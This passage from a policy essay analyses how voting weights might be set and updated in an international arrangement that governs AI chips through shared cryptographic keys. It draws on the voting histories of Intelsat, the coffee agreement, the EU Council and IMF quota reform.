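A coefficient that suits every member at the founding can stop suiting them all as production moves. At 0.40, Taiwan would start with 28.9% of the votes and a veto over rule changes. If the members reapplied the formula in 2030, Taiwan would have 23.4% and lose its veto, even though it would still make more than half of the world's advanced chips. This assumes that TrendForce's forecast for 2030 is right, that South Korea and China make all the advanced chips that the United States and Taiwan don't, and that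 the four states' shares of computing power stay the same.

### Who could check the figures?

The members would need figures that every government accepted, and the public ones are often unsuitable. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* lists 39.7 million H100-equivalents for the United States, more than twice Stanford HAI's total for the whole world. Voronoi (2025) lists a similar number for the United States and more than 23 million H100-equivalents for the United Arab Emirates, from about 188,000 chips. Each of those chips would have to be as powerful as 120 H100s, while Nvidia's average chip in 2026 is as powerful as about four. Both rankings apparently include data centres that companies had only planned. A treaty that used Voronoi's figures would give the Emirates more than a quarter of the votes, enough to block a rule change.

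Chinese figures are uncertain for other reasons. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats them as lower bounds because China's computing infrastructure is opaque. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, December 2026) reported that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had ended up in China.

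Official trade records don't resolve how much computing hardware has moved between states. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China.

A shared key arrangement could produce better figures than these. Aarne and Petrie want an international body to keep a registry of chip factories, AI chips and data centres. If only registered chips earned votes, a state would lose votes by hiding chips. The members could also count governed chips through the licence requests those chips make. In the early years, though, almost none of the world's chips would have the hardware to make these requests, so the members would have to rely on inspections and companies' own reports.

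The states would also have to agree on how to compare different chips. In arithmetic speed, one Nvidia B300 equals almost seven of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, by Epoch AI's figures. In memory bandwidth, which matters more for some work, one B300 equals only two Ascend 950s of the version with the best memory. China would get about three times as many votes for the same chips if the treaty counted bandwidth instead of arithmetic speed.

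### How cheaply could a state buy votes?

Computing power would be an inexpensive way to gain votes, by a rough calculation. Adding Nvidia's 2026 output to Stanford HAI's total gives about 40 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI puts the price of a B300 at roughly $40,000. If that is typical of what Nvidia sells, a state with no chips could get 1% of the world total for about $4 billion, not counting buildings and power. The biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on AI data centres in 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

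The chips would also do useful work, so the votes themselves would cost less than $4 billion. A state with 24% of the votes would have the strongest reason to buy more, because another two percentage points would let it block any rule change. The treaty could exclude chips in warehouses from the count, but a state could still gain votes by installing chips and leaving them idle.

Votes based on production take much longer to buy. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in 2020, and by March 2025 its planned investment there had reached $165 billion. A government could still subsidise an uneconomic factory to gain votes, but other members would know about it years before it added any.

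### Would votes for computing power reward the build-up?

The members may have created the arrangement to slow the growth of AI. Aarne and Petrie include limits on total data centre computing power among the ways to keep one state from getting too far ahead. If votes also depended on total computing power, a state that agreed to slow down would lose influence over how long the limits lasted. For example, if the United States had 72 of 100 units and stopped there while the other members grew from 28 units to 48, its share of the votes would fall from 72% to 60%.

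This objection is weaker for the largest builders, which expand mainly for commercial and military reasons. A few extra votes would hardly affect a decision to invest $670 billion. The objection is stronger for rivals close to a blocking share, since each could feel forced to build because the other was building. If both doubled their computing power, neither would gain votes relative to the other.

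The members could count only the chips that existed before negotiations began, but the weights would soon be out of date. They could also base votes on the computing power that the rules allow each state to have, whether or not it builds that much. States would then gain no votes by building more, but every negotiation over limits would also be a negotiation over votes.

The arrangement could also give states with less computing power more votes than any measure would. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a mutual veto could help lagging states persuade the leaders to slow down or share their technology. Weights based on computing power would make this harder.

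### The threat to leave

The usual reply is that weights have to reflect power, because a state without enough say can leave or build its own chips. For now, few states could build their own. Even China, which has the strongest chip industry outside the American-led supply chain, depends on foreign parts. Huawei's leading chip in 2025 used processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korean companies, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's remaining stockpile of these parts to run out in 2026. Epoch AI also forecasts that Huawei's chips will trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

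Suppliers of scarce parts have a better threat. Forethought's note suggests that they could refuse to sell the United States chips or lithography machines, offer them to China instead, or build a rival AI project, though it says many of these threats look unlikely today. A halt in supply would leave existing chips running, but new chips add so much computing power that the halt would matter within a year. This is a good reason to give production and scarce parts more weight than installed computing power.

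But a formula based only on bargaining power would give the most votes to the United States, which could leave most easily and which the others most need to restrain. Bargaining power could also shift soon after the founding. Huawei plans to start stacking layers of logic in its AI chips in 2030 to get around its manufacturing limits. If that works, China could have a credible alternative to governed chips within a few years of accepting a tenth of the votes.

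## Can votes be made to follow the facts automatically?

A treaty can make its members' legal votes follow a measured quantity, and three international bodies have done this without renegotiating the votes each year. Intelsat counted the use of its satellites, the International Coffee Organization counts trade in coffee, and the Council of the European Union counts population. None of them had to move a cryptographic key, but in a shared key arrangement, either the members about to lose votes would have to help move the key, or the chips would have to rely on whoever supplied the figures.

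### Intelsat's first quotas

Governments founded Intelsat in 1964 to build and run a global system of communications satellites. Each member paid a set percentage of the cost, called its quota, and had the same percentage of the votes. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the negotiators negotiated the quotas using estimates of international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls of more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share because it added calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

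The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) gives the United States 61.0% of the votes, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. Newcomers reduced every existing quota in proportion, but their original quotas could not total more than 17%. Dilution therefore could not take the United States below 61.0 × 0.83, or 50.6%. Forethought gives a starting share of 60.1% and a minimum of 50.5%, but these figures are inconsistent, because the maximum dilution would have reduced 60.1% to 49.9%.

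Most decisions needed only a majority of the votes cast, so the United States could win them alone if enough other members attended. Fourteen kinds of decision, including the terms for new members, needed the largest member's votes plus another 12.5. At the start, this came to 73.5 votes. The other members had only 39 between them, so they could not pass any of these decisions without the United States. Because the threshold fell along with the largest member's votes, the United States would have lost its veto if its share had fallen to 43.75%. The limit on newcomers kept its share well above that.

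The 1964 quotas changed only when members joined, left or declined to pay extra contributions, not when their use of the satellites changed. The other governments accepted this for a few years because the agreement required negotiations on a permanent one. Intelsat's governing committee had to report on the options by 1 January 1969, and the United States then had to call a conference within three months. The members were to aim for a new treaty by the start of 1970.

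The conference opened on time, but the talks lasted until 1971, and the new agreement took effect on 12 February 1973, three years late. The old terms had no expiry date and stayed in force until then, so the delay preserved the American majority. According to Forethought, American negotiators had wanted to keep the interim terms for as long as possible. They could also have blocked the new terms, because the agreement needed approval from two-thirds of the states, holding at least two-thirds of the quotas (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981).

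### Votes that followed the bill

From 1973, Intelsat members' votes followed their use of the satellites. Under the Operating Agreement, a member's investment share was its percentage of all use, measured by the charges it owed over the previous six months. Intelsat recalculated the shares every 1 March and whenever a member joined or left. Its Secretary General did the arithmetic, and the new voting weights applied from the members' next regular meeting.

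When Intelsat adjusted the shares, a member whose share had risen paid for the increase and a member whose share had fallen got money back, with both amounts based on the book value of Intelsat's assets. A member could not gain votes just by exaggerating its use, because it would have had to pay the charges for that use and then buy the larger share.

The measure still had a weakness, because Intelsat divided each member's charges by the number of days on which it owed them and ignored members with fewer than 90 such days. A member that used the satellites for 100 days therefore got the same share as one that used them at the same daily rate for the full six months.

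The members also limited what the formula could do. No member's share could fall below 0.05%. Under Article IX of the main agreement (JAXA's *Article IX*, on the Japanese space agency's website), no member of the governing board could cast more than 40% of the votes. The board divided any excess equally among its other members. If one member had 52%, 20 others would each get an extra 0.6 percentage points, which would matter to a member with 1% of the votes but hardly to one with 10%. Most domestic traffic counted towards a member's investment but earned no votes, except that domestic traffic across the high seas, such as calls to Hawaii, did earn them.

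Substantive decisions needed two-thirds of the votes and at least four board members, so a member with 40% would normally have had a veto. But a proposal could also pass with the support of all but three board members, however few votes they had. The United States therefore needed three allies to be sure of blocking a proposal.

The American share fell to roughly a quarter by the early 1980s and about a fifth by the late 1990s, as other countries' traffic grew. The 40% cap no longer had any effect, and the formula had reduced the American vote far more than the cap had. The members did not have to renegotiate the voting rule.

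They did have to amend parts of the formula. *Decreto 1472 de 2002* (2002), a Colombian decree that reproduces the agreements, records changes made in 1996 to the paragraphs on the minimum share and on requests for a smaller one. Changing the 40% cap would have taken two-thirds of the states with two-thirds of the shares, or 85% of the states whatever their shares. The heaviest users therefore could not protect or abolish the cap by themselves.

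### Coffee exporters and importers

The International Coffee Organization divides its members into exporters and importers and gives each bloc 1,000 votes. Under its 2007 agreement, every member has five basic votes. The rest are divided in proportion to the average volume of coffee each member exported or imported over the previous four calendar years. The council sets the new distribution at the start of each coffee year, on 1 October.

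A newer text, the Council of the European Union's *International Coffee Agreement 2022* (2026), keeps this system but bases half of the trade-based votes on the value of the coffee instead of its volume. This helps countries that sell more expensive beans. The votes change every October, but putting the new formula into force has taken more than four years. Members approved the text in June 2022. In April 2025, the International Coffee Organization's *ICC Résolution 486* (2025) extended the 2007 agreement to 1 February 2028. In February 2026, the EU's delegate told an International Coffee Organization (2026) working group that the EU expected to ratify the new agreement by the end of the year. The EU signed it only on 21 July 2026, according to a notice to governments, the International Coffee Organization's *International Coffee Agreement 2022* (2026).

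The basic votes reduce the largest traders' share of the votes. Suppose there are 40 exporting members. Their basic votes, at 5 each, take up 200 of the 1,000, so a country with 30% of the exports has 5 votes plus 30% of the remaining 800, or 245. If the members can't reach consensus, a decision needs 70% of the votes in each bloc, so a country needs more than 300 votes to block one alone. That would take about 37% of the exports.

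No member may have two-thirds or more of its bloc's votes. Two-thirds is just under the 70% threshold, so if every member votes, even a dominant importer needs a partner to pass anything, though it can still block any decision alone. The definitions also favour the EU, which votes as a single member, because its imports include trade between its own states. Coffee that lands in Hamburg and goes on to Vienna counts twice.

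The governments supply the figures themselves. Exporting members are responsible for issuing the certificates of origin that the organisation uses as trade statistics, and importing members report what they re-export. In the 2022 text, a member's budget contribution also depends on its trade, so a government that inflated its figures to gain votes would get a larger bill, as at Intelsat.

With two blocs, chip producers and data centre hosts would not have to agree on how to combine production with computing power. But blocs work badly in a small group. If Taiwan and South Korea formed one bloc and the United States and China the other, the coffee rules would give each of the four a veto. The cap would keep the larger state in each bloc just below two-thirds, leaving its partner with more than the 30% needed to block.

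### From negotiated weights to population in the EU

The Council of the European Union, where national ministers vote on EU laws, used to have negotiated voting weights. Under the Treaty of Nice weights, which applied from November 2004, Germany had 29 votes for about 82 million people, while Poland and Spain each had 27 for around 40 million. A 2003 draft constitution included a plan to replace these weights with a formula that counted states and their populations.

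Poland and Spain refused, and the December 2003 summit ended without a deal. Spain gave way after a change of government in 2004, and Poland followed, but French and Dutch voters rejected the constitution the next year. When EU leaders returned to the voting formula in 2007, Poland resisted again and proposed weights based on the square root of population, which would have narrowed Germany's lead.

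The leaders persuaded Poland mainly by giving it time. The Treaty of Lisbon delayed the new formula until November 2014, and any member could still insist on the Nice weights for a particular decision until the end of March 2017. Poland could therefore still use its old votes for almost ten years after the political deal of June 2007. The members also agreed to keep negotiating for a while when a group nearly large enough to block a law objected to it.

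Poland's share of the votes hardly changed, because its 7.8% under the Nice weights (27 of 345 votes) was about the same as its share of the population. Spain's share rose. But Germany's roughly doubled, from 8.4% to nearly 17%, so Poland and Spain lost their near-equality with it. Members of a chip arrangement might also resist a formula that gave a rival enough votes to block them, even if their own share didn't fall.

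Under the Lisbon formula, most laws need the support of 55% of the states, and those states must together have at least 65% of the EU's population. Each December the Council updates the population figures in its rules of procedure, using data from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, and the new figures apply from 1 January. When Britain left in 2020, every remaining state's share of the population rose, and nobody had to negotiate new weights.

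The formula has a limit here too. States with more than 35% of the population can block a law, but only if at least four of them join. Germany, France and Italy have about 47% of the population and still need a fourth state to block one.

### Why these changes could be automatic

| | Intelsat from 1973 | Coffee, 2022 text | EU Council under Lisbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic | Charges for satellite use over six months | Volume and value of trade over four years | Population |
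| Yearly date | 1 March | 1 October | 1 January |
| Who sets the new figures | Secretary General | The members' council, following the formula | The Council, using Eurostat's data |
| Help for small members | Minimum share of 0.05% | Five basic votes | A majority of states must agree |
| Limit on large members | 40% of board votes | Less than two-thirds of a bloc | Four states needed to block |

Each treaty fixed the statistic and the date in advance, so a member about to lose votes had already consented. The two councils formally adopt new figures each year, but their rules leave them almost no choice about what to adopt.

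Members may also have accepted these changes because they rarely needed their votes. Forethought notes that the members of early Intelsat made most decisions unanimously, and the coffee council has to seek consensus before it votes. The EU's ministers also usually reach agreement. In a shared key arrangement, however, every update needs enough signatures for the chips to accept it, even when nobody objects.

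The larger difference is that votes in these bodies exist only in their records. If the United States had rejected its new, smaller share in the 1970s, Intelsat could have counted its votes at that share anyway. But a chip keeps using the old weights until it receives an update it will accept.

Chips would also need a different kind of average. The coffee formula averages four years of trade so that one bad harvest doesn't move many votes. But if sales of computing power double every nine months, the latest year makes up about 62% of a four-year total, so averaging the amounts would smooth out very little. Averaging each state's yearly share of sales would weight all four years equally, but it would also delay votes for a state whose share was growing fast.

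### One yearly update in the example scheme

Suppose the treaty in the example scheme gives each member five basic votes and divides the other 75 in proportion to computing power. The table shows an invented first year, with computing power in arbitrary units.

| Member | Computing power at founding | One year later | Votes at founding | Votes one year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 84 | 40 | 33 |
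| B | 30 | 36 | 20 | 17 |
| C | 20 | 60 | 15 | 25 |
| D | 20 | 27 | 15 | 14 |
| E | 10 | 18 | 10 | 11 |
| Total | 150 | 225 | 100 | 100 |

Every member has added computing power, but C has tripled its own, so A, B and D lose votes. A still has a veto over rule changes, and C, with 25 votes, is one vote short of a veto. A and B can no longer sign an ordinary update by themselves, because they now have 50 votes instead of 60. C's ten extra votes don't let any new group sign one.

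The legal votes change on the date set in the treaty. If the members use a split key, holders of 60 old votes must still take part in resharing it. C and E, the only members that gain votes, together hold 25. They need either A or both B and D to join them, and each of those three would be helping to reduce its own votes. At least one of A and B must then erase its old shares, because the two together hold enough to sign.

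An on-chip key list gives A even more control, because no new list can pass without A's signature. If A refuses to sign, it has 33 votes under the treaty but still has 40 on every chip. The other four could use their 60 votes to restrict A's chips until it signed, but B and D would then be enforcing a change that also reduced their own votes.

The members cannot sign next year's list at the founding because they don't know what the figures will be. They could sign a list for every possible result. There are about 1.5 million ways to divide 100 whole votes among five members with at least five each, which a computer can handle. But somebody would still have to tell the chips which list to use.

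### Letting the chips read the figures

It would be simpler to put the formula on the chip. Alongside the members' keys, the chip would store the verification key of a statistics office. The office would sign a small *data table* each year, listing every member's computing power. The chip would then do four things:

1. Check the office's signature and make sure that the table is for the year after the one it already has.
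2. Give each member five votes and divide the other 75 in proportion to the figures.
3. Round the results to whole votes that add up to 100.
4. Store the new weights permanently, so that the owner can't restore the old ones.

No member would have to sign anything, and A could not stop the change. The chips must all compute the same result, so they would need an exact rounding rule, such as rounding every result down and giving the leftover votes to the members with the largest remainders. The coffee agreement bans fractional votes without giving a rounding rule, but its council can settle any doubt. The formula and the office's key would have to be in the protected storage that only a rule change can alter.

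This method works only with a key list, because a data table can't change the shares of a split key.

It also gives the office enormous power. If the office signed a table that listed B as having all the world's computing power, B would get 80 votes, enough to change every rule alone. A thief who stole the office's signing key could do the same. Whoever holds the key can therefore decide who writes firmware, even though they can't write it themselves.

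Floors and caps would limit the damage. With Intelsat's 40% cap, the same false table would give B only 40 votes. The chip could also block any change of more than five votes a year in a member's weight. Suppose the office secretly favours B, D and E, which start with 45 votes between them. One false table could take five votes each from A and C, which would bring the three to 55. They would need a second false table to pass 60. The limit would therefore give the others a year to discover the fraud, but it would also spread C's genuine gain of ten votes in the example over two years.

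Other members who discovered a false table would still need a way to stop it. The chips could wait 90 days before using a table and discard it if enough members objected. If more than 25 votes were enough, A could reject every table that reduced its weight. Raising the threshold to more than 40 votes would not help in the example, since A, B and D all lose votes and have 75 between them. An objection would therefore have to trigger a recount by another office instead of cancelling the table.

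The members could split the office's signing key among several auditors, so that no single bribed or coerced official could sign a false table. But if each of the five governments appointed an auditor who followed its orders, three of the five would have reason to reject the table in the example. The auditors would need secure terms of office and the right to inspect data centres. Eurostat has an easier job, because several million people are much harder to hide than smuggled chips.

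Charging for votes, as Intelsat did, would help discourage members from overstating their computing power. Members could pay an annual fee for each unit they declared, and the office could use the paid amounts in its table. A state that exaggerated would have to pay for the extra votes every year. The fee would do little to expose a state that hid chips to escape the rules, because that state would lose votes but also save money.

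The treaty also has to say what happens if the office doesn't issue a new table of voting weights on time. If the chips keep using the last weights, any delay helps the members whose weights are due to fall, just as the late negotiations at Intelsat helped the United States. If the chips stop working, the office can shut down data centres by not issuing a table. Keeping the last weights is probably safer, with a second office authorised to issue the table after a few months.

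A member could still delay the process by withholding its own figures. To discourage this, the office could use that member's figures from the previous year. In the example, A would then get about 30 votes instead of 33, because the others had grown.

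## What does the IMF's quota record show about founders who can block?

A founder with a veto can hold up a reform for years without voting against it, as the United States has done at the IMF. Voting shares there still shift, but mostly among other members. China's share has more than doubled since 2006, while the American share has stayed almost the same.

### Quotas, basic votes and the 85% rule

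Each IMF member has a *quota*, a sum in special drawing rights (SDRs), the Fund's unit of account. The quota determines how much the member must provide to the Fund and helps determine how much it can borrow. It also accounts for most of the member's votes. A member has one vote for every 100,000 SDRs of its quota, plus *basic votes*, which are equal in number for all members.

*IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November* (Yaregal, 2026) reports that Ethiopia has a quota of 300.7 million SDRs and 4,459 votes. Of these votes, 3,007 come from its quota and the other 1,452 are basic votes. The United States has the same number of basic votes, plus about 830,000 from its quota.

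The founders gave each member 250 basic votes. As quotas grew, basic votes fell from about 11% of the total to about 2%, until a reform agreed in 2008 fixed them at 5.502%. A chip arrangement would have the same problem if it gave each member five basic votes and kept issuing new votes for new computing power.

The IMF's founding treaty, the Articles of Agreement, requires the Board of Governors to review quotas at least every five years. Every member has a seat on this board. Changing quotas takes 85% of all the votes, and no member's quota can change without that member's consent. The United States can block any change alone:

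1. Quotas total about 476.4 billion SDRs, which makes 4,764,000 votes.
2. These are 94.498% of all votes, because basic votes make up the other 5.502%. The total is therefore about 5,041,000.
3. The American quota is 82,994 million SDRs. With basic votes, that gives the United States about 831,400 votes, or 16.5%.
4. All the other members together have 83.5%, which is less than 85%.

Smaller members can also block a change if they combine. Japan, Germany and France have about 15.5% of the votes between them, just enough.

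Members have raised the threshold for amending the Articles before, which preserved the American veto. It was originally 80% of the votes, and they raised it to 85% in 1978, as the American share was falling towards 20%. At the old threshold, the United States could not block an amendment today.

### The formula and the veto

In 2008, members agreed on a formula to guide each member's share of total quotas. It starts with a weighted sum:

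0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves

Each term is the member's share of the total for all members. GDP is a blend of 60% GDP at market exchange rates and 40% GDP adjusted for price differences between countries. Openness is the sum of the member's current payments to and receipts from the rest of the world, mainly for trade. Variability measures how much its foreign receipts and capital flows fluctuate, as a rough guide to how likely it is to need a loan. Reserves are its official holdings of foreign currency and gold.

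The IMF then raises each country's weighted sum to the power of 0.95 and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The exponent slightly favours small members. If one country's weighted sum is 150 times another's, its calculated share is only about 117 times as large.

The table compares the formula's results with actual quota shares. The actual shares for the four countries other than the United States come from the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025). The other two columns are approximate and use data from the first half of the 2020s.

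| Member | Actual quota share (%) | Share by GDP alone (%) | Share under the full formula (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 17.4 | 22 | 15 |
| China | 6.4 | 18 | 14 |
| Japan | 6.5 | 4 | 5 |
| Germany | 5.6 | 4 | 5 |
| France | 4.2 | 3 | 3 |

China's actual quota share is less than half of what the formula gives it. GDP has half the weight in the formula, so China's 18% share of GDP contributes nine percentage points, more than its entire quota share, before the formula counts trade or reserves.

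The United States could lose its veto if quotas followed the formula. Basic votes dilute the largest members' voting shares, so 15% of quotas would give it only about 14.2% of the votes, and the other members could then reach 85% without it. It needs about 15.8% of quotas to keep its veto. No rule obliges the governors to follow the formula, so the United States keeps its 17.4% of quotas until they agree on a change.

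A different formula would hurt different countries. A formula based only on GDP would protect the American veto and help China even more, but Germany and France would lose a quarter or more of their shares. European governments have reason to defend the openness term, which counts their heavy trade with one another.

### How votes moved in 2008 and 2010

In 2006, the IMF raised the quotas of China, South Korea, Mexico and Turkey. The 2008 reform, which took effect in March 2011, raised the quotas of 54 members. The 2010 reform doubled total quotas, with much larger increases for some members than others. Lawder and Shalal reported for Reuters in April 2026 that China, Brazil and India gained mainly at the expense of European countries. The table shows percentages of total quotas.

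| Member | Before 2006 | After the 2008 reform | After the 2010 reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 17.4 | 17.7 | 17.4 |
| China | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| Japan | 6.2 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Germany | 6.1 | 6.1 | 5.6 |
| France | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.2 |

No member's quota fell in SDRs. Germany's share shrank after 2010 because its quota rose by less than the average. A member that refuses its own increase keeps its old quota and loses share, so a small member's refusal doesn't hold up the others' increases. As of October 2025, two members had still not consented to their increases from the 2010 reform.

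The governors approved that reform in December 2010, but it took effect only on 26 January 2016. The new quotas needed the consent of members holding 70% of the old ones, a share the other members could reach without the United States. But the governors had also made the new quotas depend on an amendment that made the IMF's whole Executive Board elected. The amendment needed approval from three-fifths of the members, holding 85% of the votes. That required US support, so neither could take effect until the US Congress approved the amendment.

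The Obama administration had helped to negotiate the reform, but Congress did not approve it until a budget deal in December 2015. On 14 December that year, 21 members had not yet consented to their new quotas, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2016). Only the American approval was indispensable, and the reform took effect six weeks after 14 December.

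### Two reviews that moved no votes

The 15th quota review closed in February 2020 without an increase. The US government considered the IMF's resources sufficient, and the other members could not reach the required 85% of votes without it. Members instead agreed to double the New Arrangements to Borrow (NAB), credit lines the IMF can use if its quota money runs short. Lending through the NAB earns no votes, so the IMF could expand its lending capacity without changing any member's voting weight. Japan provides 18.4% of the NAB, nearly three times its quota share.

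In the 16th review, the governors agreed on 15 December 2023 to raise every quota by 50%. This would take the total from about 476 billion to 715 billion SDRs and let the IMF reduce the New Arrangements to Borrow (NAB). Quota shares would not change, because every quota would rise by the same proportion. Voting power would also stay the same, because basic votes would still be 5.502% of the total.

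In an announcement quoted by Context.ph, a Philippine news site, the IMF acknowledged that many members would have supported changing quota shares as well. The agreement called for the Executive Board to develop possible approaches by June 2025, including a new formula, for use in the 17th review. Reviews are due at least every five years, so that one should finish by December 2028.

### Waiting for one consent

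The 16th review's quota increases take effect only if members with 85% of quotas consent, up from the 70% required in 2010. The United States has 17.4% of quotas, so the other members cannot reach 85% without it.

By 30 April 2025, 109 members with 70.22% of quotas had consented, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent under the 16th GRQ* (2025). By 29 October, 23 more members had consented, but they added only 2.56 percentage points, bringing the total to 132 members with 72.78%. The 132 included China, Russia, Iran and every large European economy except Italy, but not the United States. US consent alone would have raised the total to 90.2%, well past the threshold.

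The increases also depend on cutting the NAB, which needs the consent of participants providing 90% of its credit. If a participant doesn't consent by the deadline, the IMF withdraws the proposed change to that participant's credit line and goes ahead with the rest, as long as it has the 90%. This lets the IMF proceed without a small participant that never replies. In October 2025, all but two of the 40 participants had consented. Those two provided 16.1% of the credit, almost all of it from the United States, so the IMF could not reach 90% without American consent.

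The first deadline for consents was 15 November 2024. The Executive Board has extended it by six months at a time.

| Date of decision | New deadline |
|---|---|
| 8 November 2024 | 15 May 2025 |
| 9 May 2025 | 15 November 2025 |
| 7 November 2025 | 15 May 2026 |
| 8 May 2026 | 15 November 2026 |

The last of these decisions appears in the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026). It is unclear what happened when that deadline passed. Another extension seems likely, since it needs only a majority of the votes cast on the Executive Board, and the US government was still seeking approval from Congress a month before the deadline.

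### Why Congress has not approved the increase

Janet Yellen, who was Treasury Secretary when members reached the deal, and her successor, Scott Bessent, both supported the increase, but Congress left it out of the spending bill for fiscal 2026. Lawder and Shalal report that some Republicans thought it favoured China. The increase itself would not change China's share, but the deal also included a promise to reconsider shares later. These Republicans were objecting to where the deal might lead, as a ruling group might in Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model.

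Lawmakers also disagreed about cost. The U.S. Treasury's budget document, *Treasury International Programs FY 2026 BIB*, puts the cost at zero because the United States would be exchanging one financial asset for another. Falkenheim and Shafeek (2026), in the Congressional Budget Office working paper *Estimating the Budgetary Cost of U.S. Commitments to the International Monetary Fund*, count a cost because the IMF lends to countries in trouble and may not get all its money back. Debevoise and Bombassaro (2026), in *The President’s FY27 Budget Request and the International Financial Institutions*, blame the first request's failure largely on this disagreement. They add that the budget office has since lowered its estimate and that the administration has asked again for fiscal 2027.

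French Hill, the Republican who chairs the House Financial Services Committee, tried in June to attach the approval to the annual defence bill (Hill 2026, *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*). His amendment would have allowed the government to consent to an increase of 41.5 billion SDRs, half the current American quota, once Congress had provided the funds. In return, the United States would have had to oppose any larger role for China's currency in the SDR for ten years, unless the Treasury reported that China had met conditions on its exchange rate and its treatment of debtor countries.

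The House probably left this amendment out. America's Credit Unions' *House clears FY27 NDAA, government funding through Dec. 4* describes the version that passed as having no financial services provisions. The amendment may get a second chance in the year-end package that Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) described on 3 December in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*. Congress approved the 2010 reform in a similar package, but it is unclear whether this one will include the IMF.

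### Principles before a formula

The Executive Board had no new formula by June 2025. That April, the Diriyah Declaration had called for members to agree in stages, starting with general principles. The IMF (2026) published the resulting eight *Diriyah Guiding Principles on IMF Quota and Governance Reforms* a year later, on 30 April.

The principles call for quota shares to better reflect members' positions in the world economy while protecting the poorest members. But reform must be "gradual" and "widely acceptable", and no single review should change any member's share excessively, though the text doesn't define an excessive change. It reports that members disagree over whether the 2008 formula still meets their own criteria, and says only that they have agreed to work on a new one.

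A limit on change could matter a great deal for China. The 2010 reform raised its share by 2.4 percentage points, and the 2008 formula would now give it about 7.6 points more than it has. Closing that gap would take more than three further reforms of the same size, and would last into the 2040s even if each came on schedule and took effect immediately.

Finance ministers and central bank governors on the IMF's main advisory committee endorsed the principles on 17 April in a statement (IMF, 2026). They also wanted members to finish approving the 16th review without further delay.

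In October, Bessent set out the American position for the IMF's annual meetings. *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026), a news summary of the statement, reports that the United States considered the IMF's resources sufficient and was still working to get the 16th review through Congress. He wanted future reviews to depend on whether the IMF needs more resources, and any shift in shares to reflect a new formula and members' places in the world economy.

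This accepts that shares should move eventually but could postpone the move. If members reconsider shares only when the IMF needs more money, a government that thinks the IMF has enough can keep the question from coming up.

### Five ways to hold up a change

The American veto has worked in several ways, and other governments have sometimes helped cause the delay. The table also gives an equivalent for a chip arrangement in which A can veto rule changes.

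| Method | What happened at the IMF | Equivalent for chip keys |
|---|---|---|
| Voting no, or making clear that it would | The 15th review closed without an increase | A refuses to sign a new key list |
| Failing to ratify | Congress took five years to approve the 2010 reform and has not approved the 2023 increase | A's government accepts new weights, but its legislature does not |
| Disputing the formula | Members have not replaced the 2008 formula or applied it in full | Members can't agree how to combine chip production with computing power |
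| Accepting growth without realignment | The 16th review raised every quota by 50% | Members put more chips under the keys and keep the old weights |
| Agreeing on principles first | Members adopted the Diriyah principles with no formula | The treaty promises fair weights but gives no numbers or dates |

Only the first requires a government to oppose the change openly. Failure to ratify may not reflect what the government that negotiated the deal wants, since both Yellen and Bessent wanted Congress to approve the increase. Other members can't easily punish a government for its legislature's refusal.

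The last three methods need other members to go along, and those members often have their own reasons for doing so. China consented to an equal increase that left its share unchanged, perhaps because it preferred a better-funded IMF to no agreement. European governments also benefit from delay, because it postpones cuts to their quotas. So not every year without a new formula is due to American obstruction. The evidence is much clearer for ratification, because the consent figures show which members have not approved.

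### The case for the founders' veto

The usual defence of the veto is that it protects lenders from borrowers. A large quota commits a member to provide money, which the IMF lends to countries that private lenders often avoid. If borrowers could outvote the largest contributors, they could loosen the terms of their own loans, and the contributors might stop supplying funds.

This is a good argument for giving lenders a strong say, but a weaker one for the current distribution of votes. Japan and China are also major lenders. China provides 8.7% of the NAB and 10.9% of the bilateral borrowing agreements, a second set of credit lines, but holds 6.4% of quotas. If lenders had votes in proportion to what they lend, both countries would have a claim to more votes.

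Defenders can also argue that the delay has done little harm so far. The IMF called itself adequately resourced in October 2025. Its managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, said in April 2026 that it had a "big cushion", and Lawder and Shalal put its lending capacity at $1 trillion. The 16th review would mostly replace borrowed money with quota money, so the delay does not leave the IMF short by the full amount of the quota increase.

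But the borrowed money is less secure. The Bretton Woods Committee's *BWC Backgrounder*, which supports the increase, calls quotas the IMF's most stable source of funding. By October 2025, 36 lenders had extended their bilateral agreements, but 29 of those will end in December 2027 even if the quota increase is still pending. Six others had yet to approve extensions, which temporarily reduced the IMF's lending capacity by about 2%.

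The best evidence for the defence is that shares moved in 2008 and 2010. China's rose from 3.0% to 6.4%, even though the United States could have blocked both reforms. But both reforms left the United States well above the 15% of votes it needs to keep its veto, and the IMF has yet to adopt a reform that would take it below that level. The record therefore shows that a founder may let shares shift among other members, but it includes no example of a founder giving up its own blocking share.

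### Which lessons apply to chip keys

Chip negotiators would face the same risk that a legislature rejects what its government promised. In the example scheme, A's president might promise to support more votes for C, but if A's legislature refused, C would still have 15 votes.

The United States loses no votes when the IMF misses a deadline, because the old quotas continue and the Board sets another date. A deadline in a chip treaty would put no more pressure on A, since the chips would also keep their old voting weights.

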